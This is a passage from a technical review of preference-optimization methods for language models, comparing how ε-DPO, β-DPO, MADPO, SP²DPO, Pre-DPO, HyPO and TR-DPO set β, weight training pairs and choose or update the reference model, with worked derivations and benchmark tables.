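With the exact formula for whole responses, the gap would be the reference model's gap plus λΔ. A smaller β would then widen it whenever the margin Δ was positive, and the test would only check the margin's sign. Working token by token adds a correction. Differentiating the estimated gap with respect to λ, at λ = 1, gives

Δ − (K_w − K_l)

K_w is the reverse KL between the two models' next-token distributions, summed over the positions in the chosen response. K_l is the same sum for the rejected response. When ε is small, β goes down if this expression is positive and up if it is negative.

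Because K_w and K_l are sums over tokens, the test depends on response length. A chosen response much longer than the rejected one tends to have a larger K_w, which pushes β up. Lee and colleagues print four example pairs from the HH dialogues, and β rises in the two where the chosen response is longer and falls in the two where it is shorter. One of the pairs has an implicit reward gap of 30.4 in favor of the chosen response and still gets a larger β. Four examples picked for their extreme margins are weak evidence, but it would be easy to compare pairs whose two responses are equally long.

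The calculation also implies that when ε is tiny, β should be raised or lowered for nearly every pair, since the gap can fail to change steadily only near a turning point. Lee and colleagues instead found that β changed for more pairs when ε was larger. Rounding may explain this, because low-precision arithmetic can hide very small differences between the gaps.

### One update with β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01

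Take two pairs for which the reference model prefers the rejected response by 40. The policy has made more progress on one than on the other:

| | Partly learned pair | Confusing pair |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gap | −30 | −39 |
| Margin Δ | 10 | 1 |
| K_w − K_l | 3 | 4 |
| Estimated gap at β = 0.0990 | −29.93 | −39.03 |
| Estimated gap at β = 0.1010 | −30.07 | −38.97 |
| New β | 0.0990 | 0.1010 |
| Update weight at β = 0.1 | 0.02689 | 0.04750 |
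| Update weight at the new β | 0.02682 | 0.04796 |

The update weight, β · σ(−βΔ), falls by 0.3% for the partly learned pair and rises by 1% for the confusing one.

Suppose that a batch of 128 pairs contains 70 that lower β, 40 that raise it and 18 that leave it unchanged. The average β across the batch is 0.09977, which becomes the current β for the next batch. If the proportions stayed the same for 480 updates, about one pass over UltraFeedback, β would fall from 0.1 to 0.034.

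Within any batch, the largest β is only 2% above the smallest. The shared β can drift by far more than that during training, so ε-DPO may work mainly as an automatic schedule for β. To measure how much the per-pair differences add, one could copy the shared β from an ε-DPO run step by step and apply it to every pair.

### Benchmark scores and KL

For the main experiments, Lee and colleagues trained Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 3 8B Instruct for one epoch on UltraFeedback prompts. Each model had written its own responses, and a small ranking model called PairRM had chosen the better and worse ones. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard, another automatic test with difficult user requests:

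| Method | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Llama, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 17.1 | 12.6 | 26.0 | 22.3 |
| DPO | 26.8 | 16.3 | 40.3 | 32.6 |
| SimPO | 32.1 | 21.0 | 44.7 | 33.8 |
| ε-DPO | 35.6 | 17.2 | 46.4 | 36.7 |

ε-DPO had the best length-controlled score on both models. On Mistral, however, SimPO was ahead on Arena-Hard and also on AlpacaEval 2 without the length correction, by 34.8% to 29.6%.

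Lee and colleagues copied the DPO and SimPO scores from the SimPO paper, and the β-DPO score of 43.4% for Llama from the β-DPO paper. They used the SimPO paper's data and most of its settings, started β at 0.01, which had worked best for DPO in that paper, and searched over four learning rates and three values of ε. Copied baselines can still mislead, because results vary even between papers that follow the same settings. Wu and colleagues also followed the SimPO settings, but their DPO baseline for Mistral scored 21.0%, almost six points below the figure in the table. This gap is nearly as large as ε-DPO's lead over DPO on Llama. The three-point lead over β-DPO is also uncertain, since a score near 46% has a standard error of up to about 1.8 points.

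Their other experiment is a fairer comparison because they ran every method themselves. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on the chosen responses in the HH dialogues, then trained it with starting β values of 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. They used PairRM to compare the model's answers with the chosen responses in the test data. ε-DPO's best win rate was higher than DPO's. TR-DPO, which updates the reference model during training, moved further from the original model and had a lower win rate than ε-DPO at the same KL.

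This is better evidence that ε-DPO performs well for a given amount of divergence. But all the runs used a learning rate of 10^−6, and each curve is based on four starting values of β. Tuning the learning rate for each β, or using a simple schedule, might have improved DPO's curve.

### The disagreement with β-DPO

β-DPO raises β when the implicit reward gap is large. Lee and colleagues tested their own rule on policies trained with ordinary DPO and found the opposite tendency. Pairs that would get a larger β had smaller gaps on average than pairs that would get a smaller one.

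Wu and colleagues worry about overfitting to pairs with a large gap, while Lee and colleagues take a small gap as a sign that the policy is confused about the pair. Lee and colleagues want a larger β for such pairs because it scales up the gradient, and they suspect that β-DPO's per-pair version failed because it gave confusing pairs too little weight.

In one example from Lee and colleagues, a user asks about the background of the singer Bessie Smith. The chosen response offers only Wikipedia links, while the rejected one attempts a biography. The label is probably wrong, but the policy has learned it thoroughly, with an implicit reward gap of 88. β-DPO's per-pair rule would raise β for this pair, whereas ε-DPO lowers it. Lee and colleagues object that a larger β would strengthen a harmful update, but at such a large gap, a larger β weakens the update.

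### The threshold at 1.28

To see when this happens, differentiate the update weight with respect to β, holding Δ fixed:

d/dβ [ β · σ(−βΔ) ] = σ(−βΔ) · [ 1 − βΔ · σ(βΔ) ]

The expression in square brackets determines the sign and is zero when βΔ · σ(βΔ) = 1, which happens at βΔ ≈ 1.28. Below that point a larger β strengthens the update, and above it a larger β weakens it. At the threshold, the probability of the recorded preference under the implicit reward is 78%. The same number determines where KL peaked in Kruzhilov's model, since the solution there, v ≈ 3.59, has a logarithm of 1.28.

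For β = 0.1, raising β by 1% has these effects:

| Margin Δ | βΔ | Update weight | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −2 | 0.088 | +1.2% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.050 | +1.0% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.027 | +0.3% |
| 12.8 | 1.28 | 0.022 | 0 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.012 | −0.8% |
| 40 | 4 | 0.0018 | −2.9% |

This explains why β-DPO's per-pair rule reduced the weight of pairs at both extremes. ε-DPO tends to increase the weight of both. In the Bessie Smith example, even if 88 is the margin before multiplication by β, βΔ is 8.8 and a 1% cut in β increases the update weight by about 8%. This does little harm because the weight is still only about 0.000016 after the increase. Still, ε-DPO also strengthens pairs other than the confusing ones that Lee and colleagues had in mind.

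*ξ-DPO* explains β-DPO's original experiment in much the same way. In data with large gaps, a larger β puts more weight on pairs the policy ranks in the wrong order and almost none on pairs it already separates well. The analysis uses SimPO, whose gaps are averaged per token. At a gap of 0.5, the update weight is 0.38 with β = 5 and 0.07 with β = 10. *ξ-DPO* therefore describes β as an implicit filter on the data.

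Lee and colleagues trained for one epoch, so each pair's own β only set the weight of one update, as in β-DPO. The shared β affected every later update, so any control over KL more plausibly came from it.

### Margin Adaptive DPO: weights instead of beta

Rho's Margin Adaptive DPO (MADPO) keeps β fixed and weights the pairs openly. It first trains a separate reward model on the same comparisons. If h is that model's reward for the chosen response minus its reward for the rejected one, the pair's DPO loss is multiplied by

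w = σ(c · h) / σ(h)

The coefficient c is above 1 for close pairs, where |h| is below a threshold, and below 1 for obvious ones. Rho shows that if the data contained verdicts in both directions, at the rates the reward model predicts, the weighted loss would be lowest at βΔ = c · h rather than at h. The policy would learn an exaggerated preference on close pairs and a weakened one on obvious pairs, as if β were smaller for close pairs and larger for obvious ones.

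To keep the weight from growing too large, Rho sets w to 1 when the reward model strongly disagrees with the label, which largely cancels the muting. For an obvious pair with h = 8, c = 0.5 and a threshold of 7, the target should drop from 8 to 4, but that would require giving the rare reversed verdicts about 54 times their normal weight. With their weight set to 1, the target is 7.98.

Most datasets have only one judgment per pair, so the weights matter more than these targets. The weight w always lies between 0.5 and 2 when the reward model agrees with the label, but it can be much smaller when the reward model mildly disagrees. With c = 4, a pair with h = 1 has a weight of 1.34 and a pair with h = −1 has a weight of 0.07. Rho describes the weighting as amplification of close pairs, but it also reduces the influence of labels that the reward model disagrees with.

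Rho's ablation on the TL;DR summaries fits this picture. A language model compared each version's summaries with those of the untrained model. These are wins minus losses, with ranges across sampling temperatures:

| Method | Net win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | 42 to 45% |
| MADPO, weights on obvious pairs only | 48 to 52% |
| MADPO, weights on close pairs only | 80 to 83% |

The full method tied with the version that weights only close pairs, except when the models always picked the most likely next token, where the full method led by 5.2 points. Weights alone, with one β for every pair, can thus produce a large gain. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of stressing close pairs from that of discounting doubtful labels, but setting w to 1 whenever h is negative would.

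### Other rules for setting a pair's strength

He and colleagues choose each β in SP²DPO before training. Three language models rate how large the difference between the two responses is and how confident they are that the label is right, both from 0 to 1. For a single rating, the formula is

β_i = 0.03 + 0.27 · (size × confidence)

A difference of 0.8 with a confidence of 0.9 gives β_i = 0.22. The larger β gives a pair more influence on training only at first. Once the margins exceed about 10, a pair with β = 0.3 has less weight than one with β = 0.03 at the same margin.

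The results for SP²DPO on AlpacaEval 2 are modest. These are length-controlled win rates:

| Method | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 4.8 | 39.0 | 30.7 |
| Random β for each pair | 6.0 | 39.4 | 32.0 |
| DPO, best of three β values | 7.5 | 41.1 | 34.8 |
| SP²DPO, ratings combined | 6.8 | 41.0 | 34.2 |

The ratings did better than random values on all three models, so they probably carry some useful information. But combining the ratings never beat a single well-chosen β, even though He and colleagues tried only 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for DPO, well above the values that worked best on UltraFeedback in other sweeps. With the best combination of annotator and prompt for each model, SP²DPO led slightly on Qwen and by one point on Gemma. That comparison favors SP²DPO, because they chose the combinations using the same benchmark score.

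Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, let the loss itself determine the scale. Applied to DPO, their loss for one pair is

L = −κ · log σ( βΔ / κ ) + ρκ

At every update, the algorithm finds the κ within fixed limits that minimizes this loss, while ρ is a constant for all pairs. The coefficient inside σ is then β/κ, but the factor κ in front cancels the effect of this division on the initial update size, as in Kruzhilov's normalized loss. With ρ = −0.5, the best κ keeps βΔ/κ near 1.39 for any pair with a positive margin until κ reaches a limit. A larger margin therefore means a larger κ and a smaller effective β, so well-separated pairs continue to contribute to training. ε-DPO usually adjusts β in the same direction. Hong and colleagues report better policies from Llama 2 7B, with Claude 2 as the judge.

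*MixDPO* (2026) departs further from these rules by treating β as a random variable, to represent variation in how strongly people hold their preferences.

### Separating KL control from reweighting

Kruzhilov's normalized loss suggests a way to tell the two explanations apart. Fix a value β_i for each pair in advance, for instance with He and colleagues' ratings, and let β̄ be the average. Then train four policies that differ only in where β_i appears:

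| Run | Update weight |
|---|---|
| One β for all pairs | β̄ · σ(−β̄Δ) |
| β_i outside σ only | β_i · σ(−β̄Δ) |
| β_i inside σ only | β̄ · σ(−β_iΔ) |
| Per-pair β as usual | β_i · σ(−β_iΔ) |

Putting β_i only outside σ gives each pair a fixed weight, and the gradients of all pairs fade at the same margin. If β_i is only inside, all pairs start with equal weight but their gradients fade at different margins. If the benefit of a per-pair β comes from reweighting, the run with β_i outside should keep most of it. If it comes from limiting how far the policy moves on each pair, the run with β_i inside should keep it, and the benefit should grow over several epochs as training repeats the pairs. He and colleagues prove that no fixed weights can reproduce a per-pair β at every margin, so the two versions differ, but the proof doesn't show which one improves the answers.

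In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) test one baseline that subtracts the difference in UltraFeedback scores inside σ, as a target for the margin, and another that multiplies the loss by that difference. Their method infers the targets by comparing preference pairs with each other, and they tried two ways of sampling those comparisons with the same loss. Sampling strong preferences more often gave better answers, while using every pair equally gave the best accuracy on held-out preferences, about eight points above the nearest baseline. How often training uses a pair can evidently change the result even when β and the form of the loss stay the same.

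The four runs would also need tuned learning rates and a direct measurement of KL. After training, each policy would generate several answers to every training prompt, and the reverse KL could be averaged separately over prompts with large and small β_i. The baseline would be another run with the same β_i values shuffled among the pairs. If a pair's β controls KL, a large β_i should lower the divergence on that pair's prompt compared with the shuffled run.

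## Using a different model as the reference: stronger models and Pre-DPO

The choice of reference model, like β, affects how much each pair counts in training, because DPO measures the policy's progress on every pair against the reference model's probabilities. All pairs have the same weight at the first update if the reference is a frozen copy of the starting model, but with any other reference the weights differ from the start.

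### The reference as an offset

For each pair, the loss uses the reference model only through its log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses. This gap is a constant, and in the gradient it appears only inside σ:

∇L = −β · σ( β [ reference gap − policy gap ] ) · ∇(policy gap)

On any single pair, the gradient therefore points towards a wider policy gap, whatever the reference is. The reference gap determines how large the gradient is and when it fades.

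Call the reference gap minus the starting policy's gap the offset. If the two models are identical, the offset is 0 and every pair starts with a sigmoid weight of σ(0) = 0.5. Otherwise the margin Δ starts at minus the offset. Here is one pair with three possible references, at β = 0.1 and with a starting policy gap of −20:

| Reference gap | Offset | Starting margin | Starting weight | Policy gap when βΔ reaches 1 |
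|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | +10 | −10 | 0.73 | 0 |
| −20 (same model) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −10 |
| −30 | −10 | 10 | 0.27 | −20 |

If the reference separates the pair better than the policy does, the pair gets more weight and a higher target. In the bottom row, the policy has reached the target before training begins.

β multiplies the offset, so it also controls how much the choice of reference matters. At β = 0.01, offsets of +10 and −10 give starting weights of 0.525 and 0.475, hardly different from 0.5. At β = 1, the weights are almost exactly 1 and 0. Training then widens the policy's gap to roughly the reference's gap on each pair and nearly stops. *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (2025) describes the reference as a source of knowledge distillation, the training of one model to imitate another. At large β this is a fair description, but the imitation works in one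 direction only. If the policy already separates a pair more widely than the reference does, DPO doesn't narrow its gap.

### Stronger references for Mistral and Tulu 2

Liu and colleagues tried two stronger references on the models from their β sweep. One was Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, which scores 20.55% on AlpacaEval 2, and the other was Llama 3 70B Instruct, which scores 34.40%. The policies still started from the Mistral and Tulu 2 SFT models. These are their length-controlled win rates in percent:

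| Policy and reference | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.005 | Best with own SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral with Mistral Instruct | 18.74 | 20.25 | 19.58 | 17.18 | 15.34 | 16.25 |
| Mistral with Llama 3 | 13.29 | 9.59 | 10.99 | 15.37 | 11.70 | 16.25 |
| Tulu 2 with Mistral Instruct | 7.61 | 7.85 | degenerate | degenerate | degenerate | 10.46 |
| Tulu 2 with Llama 3 | 9.79 | 11.17 | 10.31 | 9.16 | 3.29 | 10.46 |

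Only Mistral with Mistral Instruct as the reference shows a clear gain. Its best score is 4 points above the best with its own SFT model as the reference, about twice the standard error of the difference. It was also ahead by 0.9 to 5.6 points at all three values of β in the table that Liu and colleagues tested with both references, so the gain doesn't depend on the choice of β. But the trained policy did no better than Mistral Instruct, a finished model of the same size, so a developer who only wanted a good 7-billion-parameter assistant could have used that instead.

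Tulu 2's gain of 0.7 points with Llama 3 as the reference is well within the noise. With Mistral Instruct as the reference, Tulu 2 scored below its SFT model's 8.50% at every β where it still produced usable text, and it had already broken down at β = 0.1. With its own SFT model as the reference, it did not break down until β was lowered to 0.005.

The best β was 1.0 in the two combinations that improved on the SFT reference, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 before. The offset may explain the increase. Suppose a pair needs a policy gap of 10 and the SFT model's gap is −40. The margin has to reach 50 with the SFT model as the reference, but only 10 with a better reference whose gap is already 0, so training reaches the same βΔ with a β five times larger. A larger β also gives the offsets more weight, which helps if they carry useful information.

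### How well compatibility explains the results

Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger reference helps only if it is compatible with the policy, probably by having a similar architecture or pre-training data. They describe both Mistral models as fine-tuned from the same base model. Tulu 2 comes from Llama 2, the predecessor of Llama 3.

Four combinations of models, with one run at each β, are weak evidence for this. The only large gain came from two closely related models, and the only clear failure came from two unrelated ones. The other two combinations do little to distinguish compatible from incompatible models. Mistral scored 0.9 points lower with Llama 3 as the reference than with the SFT reference, Tulu 2 scored 0.7 points higher, and both differences could be chance. Mistral's scores with Llama 3 also vary erratically with β, so its best score may be due to chance. Llama 3 70B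 differs from Mistral Instruct in both size and family, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

The reference model and the model being trained don't seem to need the same tokenizer. Training worked with Tulu 2 and Llama 3, which split text into tokens differently. Standard DPO uses the reference model only to get the total log-probability of each response, and each model can calculate that with its own tokens.

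A later experiment showed little sign of a family effect. Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct separately with each of seven references. Three were Qwen models, including the policy's starting model, and the others were Llama, Mistral, Yi and Phi models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. All gave similar results except Phi-3 Medium, the largest.

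Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that the choice of reference matters little, because the reference mainly keeps the text grammatical while the policy learns what to prefer from the preference data. They compare the reference's role to ridge regression, a statistical method that pulls estimates towards zero for stability, even though nobody expects zero to be the right answer. They also tried combining all seven references in several ways. On SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety and helpfulness, each of the six good references did better alone than any of the combinations.

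The experiment was small, though, with 5,000 pairs, one epoch and a policy of half a billion parameters. Wu and Echarghaoui did not fully tune β, and they measured how accurately the policy ranked pairs rather than how good its answers were. In the earlier β sweep, policies that ranked pairs more accurately sometimes gave much worse answers. The loss also averaged log-probabilities over tokens, which makes the offsets far smaller, so very different references produce similar weights unless β is correspondingly larger.

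Phi-3's failure suggests another explanation for both experiments. Of the seven references, it had the widest gaps between chosen and rejected responses and was also the most often wrong. Such a reference produces large offsets that favor the wrong pairs, whichever family it belongs to. A developer can check for this before training by measuring how large the offsets are and how often they favor the chosen response. Liu and colleagues suggest KL divergence as a measure of compatibility but note that it is hard to estimate. Offsets can be computed without sampling, and the loss depends on them directly.

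### Pre-DPO: training twice from the same start

A developer without a suitable stronger model can make a reference by running DPO once. The method in *Pre-DPO* has three steps:

1. Train the SFT model on the preference data with DPO or SimPO.
2. Freeze the result and use it as the "guiding" reference.
3. Go back to the original SFT model and train it with DPO on the same data, using the guiding reference.

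Since both runs start from the same SFT model, the offset of each pair in the final run equals the margin that the first run reached on it. At β = 0.05, the starting weights are:

| Margin after the first run | Starting weight in the final run |
|---|---|
| 60 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| −20 | 0.27 |

Ordinary DPO instead reduces a pair's weight as its margin grows. At the same β, a pair whose margin has reached 60 has a weight of only 0.05. Pre-DPO starts the new run with the most weight on these pairs, because the first run showed that the model can learn them. Pairs that conflicted with the rest of the training get less. This may filter out some wrong labels, but a wrong label that the model learned thoroughly in the first run gets extra weight.

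*Pre-DPO* reports results for four models trained on UltraFeedback prompts. The two base models first went through supervised fine-tuning and then trained on the dataset's own pairs. The two instruction-tuned models trained on pairs of their own answers, which a reward model had scored. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Model | SFT model | DPO | Pre-DPO, DPO guide | SimPO | Pre-DPO, SimPO guide |
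|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Base | 6.1 | 10.5 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 18.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 19.0 | 36.3 | 39.3 | 33.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Base | 18.6 | 24.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 31.2 | 52.2 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 54.6 |

The policy scored higher than its guide in all eight comparisons, by 2.5 points on average. Most of the individual gains are within two standard errors, but gains in all eight are unlikely to be due to chance. On Arena-Hard, the policy scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons. Its answers were mostly about as long as before.

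Liu and colleagues had tried the same procedure on Mistral in 2024, with much weaker results. When they used their best DPO model as the reference, the retrained policy scored 16.75% at β = 1.0, above the reference's 16.24%. At the other four values of β, it scored between 14.80% and 15.20%, below the reference.

### Extra training or a smaller effective beta

Pre-DPO takes about twice as much training as DPO, so the extra computation might explain the gain. *Pre-DPO* tests this by running ordinary DPO for two epochs instead of one. The score rose from 10.5% to 11.0% for the Llama base model and fell from 36.3% to 35.2% for the instruction-tuned one, whereas Pre-DPO reached 12.5% and 39.3%. On these two models, a second epoch with the original reference didn't produce the same gain. But longer training often needs a larger β or a lower learning rate, and the paper lists no separately tuned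 settings for the two-epoch runs.

The effect on β is harder to judge. If both runs reached their theoretical optimum with the same reward r, then by the formula for π*, the guide would be proportional to π_SFT · exp(r/β₁), and the final policy would be

π(y|x) ∝ π_SFT(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) · (1/β₁ + 1/β₂) )

Here β₁ and β₂ are the values used in the two runs. This is the same policy that a single DPO run from the SFT model would reach with a β of β₁β₂/(β₁ + β₂), which is always smaller than either. In theory, then, Pre-DPO with a DPO guide is just DPO with a smaller β. The tuned settings give these values:

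| Model | β₁ | β₂ | Equivalent single β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Base | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.0045 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Base | 0.005 | 0.2 | 0.0049 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0083 |

For three of the four models, the equivalent β is so close to β₁ that the change in β could hardly add a point or more. For the instruction-tuned Llama, the equivalent β is 0.025, half of β₁. That value was not among the seven searched, so a better-chosen β might account for some of this model's gain.

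Real runs don't reach the optimum, however, so the actual margins may have grown by much more or less than this formula implies. For both base models, the best β for ordinary DPO was also the smallest in the search, so an even smaller value might have narrowed the gap to Pre-DPO. The learning rate also rose from 6 × 10^−7 under ordinary DPO to 10 × 10^−7 under Pre-DPO for the instruction-tuned Llama, and from 5 × 10^−7 to 10 × 10^−7 for the instruction-tuned Qwen, although the search for ordinary DPO included the same rates.

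Another ablation splits UltraFeedback into halves A and B, trains a guide on each, and tries both guides on both halves. The policy was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model:

| Training data | Ordinary DPO | Guide trained on the same half | Guide trained on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.6 | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| B | 13.9 | 14.1 | 13.8 |

*Pre-DPO* concludes that a guide works best on pairs it has already seen. The scores fit that conclusion, but each has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and neither guide made any real difference on half B.

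The paper also shows that pairs have higher weights after Pre-DPO than after ordinary DPO, and presents this as evidence that training uses the data better. But for any given policy, replacing the SFT model with a guide that has wider gaps raises the weights automatically. A better test would be to shuffle the guide's offsets among the pairs. If the gain disappeared, that would mean it depends on which pairs get more weight. If it remained, a generally higher target would be enough to explain it. A second baseline could be ordinary DPO trained at a smaller β until its average margin over the SFT model matched Pre-DPO's.

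### Preference data from an unknown source

DPO's derivation doesn't require the reference model to have generated the responses, but in the original recipe, Rafailov and colleagues describe sampling two responses from the reference and having people compare them. With a public dataset, they recommend using the SFT model that generated the responses as the reference. If that model is unavailable, they fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use it as both the reference and the starting point for DPO training, to reduce the mismatch between the reference and the unknown source of the data.

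The substitute is imperfect because the real source also generated the rejected responses, which fine-tuning on the chosen ones leaves out. It creates no offsets, since the policy starts from the same fine-tuned model, so any benefit has to come from starting closer to the data rather than from weighting the pairs differently.

Xu and colleagues tested similar advice on SafeRLHF. They began with a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned to follow instructions on an unrelated dataset, Alpaca. DPO raised the share of safe answers from 41.6% to 55.4%, but the helpfulness score fell from −2.62 to −4.19. When they first fine-tuned the model on safe responses from SafeRLHF and used the result as the reference, the share of safe answers after DPO was 71.8% and the helpfulness score was −1.62.

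Part of this gain comes directly from imitating safe answers. Xu and colleagues also report 52.1% safe answers for a Llama 2 7B SFT model, which appears to be the fine-tuned model before DPO. If so, DPO raised its share of safe answers by about 20 points, compared with 14 for the Alpaca model. The starting model and the reference changed together, so the contribution of the reference alone is unknown. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised the share of safe answers to 80.8%, and also removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%, though helpfulness fell. Developers can instead change the data to fit the model. With new pairs written by the fine-tuned model and labelled by a reward model, one round of DPO reached 86.7% safe answers.

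Matching the data to the model doesn't always help. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), a lightly fine-tuned Mistral model did better with pairs from the stronger Qwen2.5 than with its own, probably because Qwen's answers were much better. Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B, which had already been trained extensively as assistants, did worse with outside pairs. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) accordingly treats extra fine-tuning on chosen responses as a setting to tune, and compares runs with and without it for each method. That seems sensible for a dataset of unknown origin, because it adds only one short supervised run.

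### When the reference prefers the rejected response

A reference model can also give the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call such a pair pessimistic. DPO can reduce the pair's weight while the policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability, which they call premature satisfaction. For example, with a reference gap of −3, a policy gap of −1 and β = 1, the weight has already dropped to 0.12.

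A better reference reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Yuan and colleagues measured three versions of Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback. Even the one trained with SimPO, which targets the policy's own ranking, was pessimistic on about 45% of pairs. They compared total log-probabilities, so some of these pairs may count as pessimistic only because the chosen response is longer.

Their remedy replaces every negative reference gap with zero and leaves the others alone:

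L = −log σ( β [ policy gap − max(0, reference gap) ] )

They call this Hybrid-DPO, or HyPO, but it is unrelated to the hybrid preference optimization of Song and colleagues, which adds a KL penalty. With the SFT model as the reference and otherwise identical settings, the clipped loss raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3 8B from 24.3% to 28.8%. Adding supervised training on the chosen responses to ordinary DPO gave a win rate of only 26.1%. The clipped loss also raised the share of held-out pairs that the policy ranked correctly from 55.9% to 60.4%.

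The example with β = 1 makes premature satisfaction look more severe than it was in this experiment, which used β = 0.01. With the smaller β, the same gaps give a weight of 0.495, and the weight falls to 0.27 only when the margin reaches 100. Clipping still raises the initial weight of a pair with a reference gap of −40 from 0.50 to 0.60, and training has to increase the policy's gap by an additional 40 to reach the same loss.

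A smaller β also makes training push gaps further, and it raised ranking accuracy in the earlier sweep. Yuan and colleagues tried only β = 0.01 and 0.1 for DPO, but the sweep with tuned learning rates found 0.003 best for a similar Llama model. A smaller β might therefore produce some of the improvement without clipping.

Their full method also uses a SimPO-trained model as the reference, much as Pre-DPO does. Replacing that reference with the SFT model lowered the base model's score from 34.7% to 29.3%, and replacing it with the starting model lowered the instruction-tuned model's score from 49.5% to 45.3%. These results support using a preference-trained reference from the same family, though the method also includes clipping and a fixed extra target margin of 10.

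Clipping relies on correct labels. If the judge mislabels a pair and the reference model rightly assigns a higher probability to the rejected response, the clipped loss pushes the policy harder towards the worse response. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this risk for very noisy data.

### What the policy is anchored to

In ordinary DPO, the reference model is also the starting model, so staying close to one means staying close to the other. This is no longer true with a different reference, because the KL penalty in the derivation measures distance only from the reference, and the formula for π* doesn't contain the starting model.

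Take a prompt with two possible responses. The starting model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the reference gives the better one 0.9. If judges prefer that response 73% of the time and β = 1, the best policy gives it a probability of 0.96. Reaching this policy changes the two reverse KL divergences in opposite directions:

| | KL from the reference | KL from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
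| Before training | 0.51 | 0 |
| Best policy | 0.03 | 0.53 |

When the reference is a different model, a strong penalty would require the policy to move away from its starting point, because the best policy approaches the reference as β grows. In the Mistral experiment, this would mean turning the SFT model into Mistral Instruct, regardless of the preference data.

As the three-response example showed, the DPO loss does not enforce the penalty. When the reference is a different model, small steps and early stopping keep the policy near the starting model, whereas the penalty would keep it near the reference. A reference that disagrees strongly with the starting model can also require large changes on some pairs from the first update, which may be why Tulu 2 broke down so early with Mistral Instruct.

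Neither Liu and colleagues nor *Pre-DPO* reports the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference model or from the starting model. Measuring both would show whether a policy trained with a stronger reference had moved towards that reference or only away from its starting point.

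## TR-DPO: updating the reference during training

TR-DPO repeatedly moves the reference model towards the current policy during a single training run, whereas Pre-DPO changes it once, between two runs. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, named the method after trust-region optimization, where each step stays close to the previous solution. They found that TR-DPO gives better answers than DPO at the same KL divergence from the original SFT model. Lee and colleagues found that TR-DPO needs a larger KL divergence than ε-DPO to reach the same quality.

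### Soft and hard updates

Training begins like ordinary DPO, with the SFT model as both policy and reference. If θ stands for the policy's weights and θ_ref for the reference model's, the two kinds of update are:

- Soft update: after every training step, θ_ref ← αθ + (1 − α)θ_ref.
- Hard update: after every τ steps, θ_ref ← θ.

With α = 0 the method is ordinary DPO. A larger α or a smaller τ makes the reference follow the policy more closely.

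For example, at β = 0.05, a pair whose margin Δ has reached 40 has βΔ = 2, a loss of 0.127 and a sigmoid weight of 0.12. A hard update copies the policy into the reference, which resets the margin to 0 and raises the loss to 0.693 and the weight to 0.5, although the policy hasn't changed. To bring the loss back down to 0.127, training has to widen the policy's log-probability gap between the two responses by another 40.

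The soft update is harder to interpret. If it were applied at every step and the policy's weights moved by the same amount each time, the reference would trail the policy by (1 − α)/α steps, which is two-thirds of a step at α = 0.6 and nine steps at α = 0.1. Margins would stay near zero, every pair would keep a weight of about 0.5, and β would only scale the gradient, an effect Adam mostly cancels. Yet both α and β made a clear difference in the experiments. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) describes the version in TRL, a widely used training library, as a blend applied once every set number of steps. That would let margins grow between updates, which fits the results better.

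Both kinds of update lengthened DPO training by only 3 to 4%. However, the reference model has to stay in memory, because a developer can't compute its log-probabilities in advance as the Tulu 3 team did.

### The curvature argument

During DPO training, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses often fall together, which frees probability for text outside the data. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that this is hard to reverse once it starts, because the loss becomes flat. Their argument uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. With s = −βΔ, the Hessian for one pair is

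∇²L = σ(s) · ∇²s + σ(s)(1 − σ(s)) · ∇s(∇s)ᵀ

The factors in front of both terms approach zero as the margin grows. At β = 0.05 they are:

| Margin Δ | σ(s) | σ(s)(1 − σ(s)) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 60 | 0.047 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 |

A hard update returns every pair to the top row. Gorbatovski and colleagues hope the restored curvature lets training leave a phase in which the chosen responses keep losing probability.

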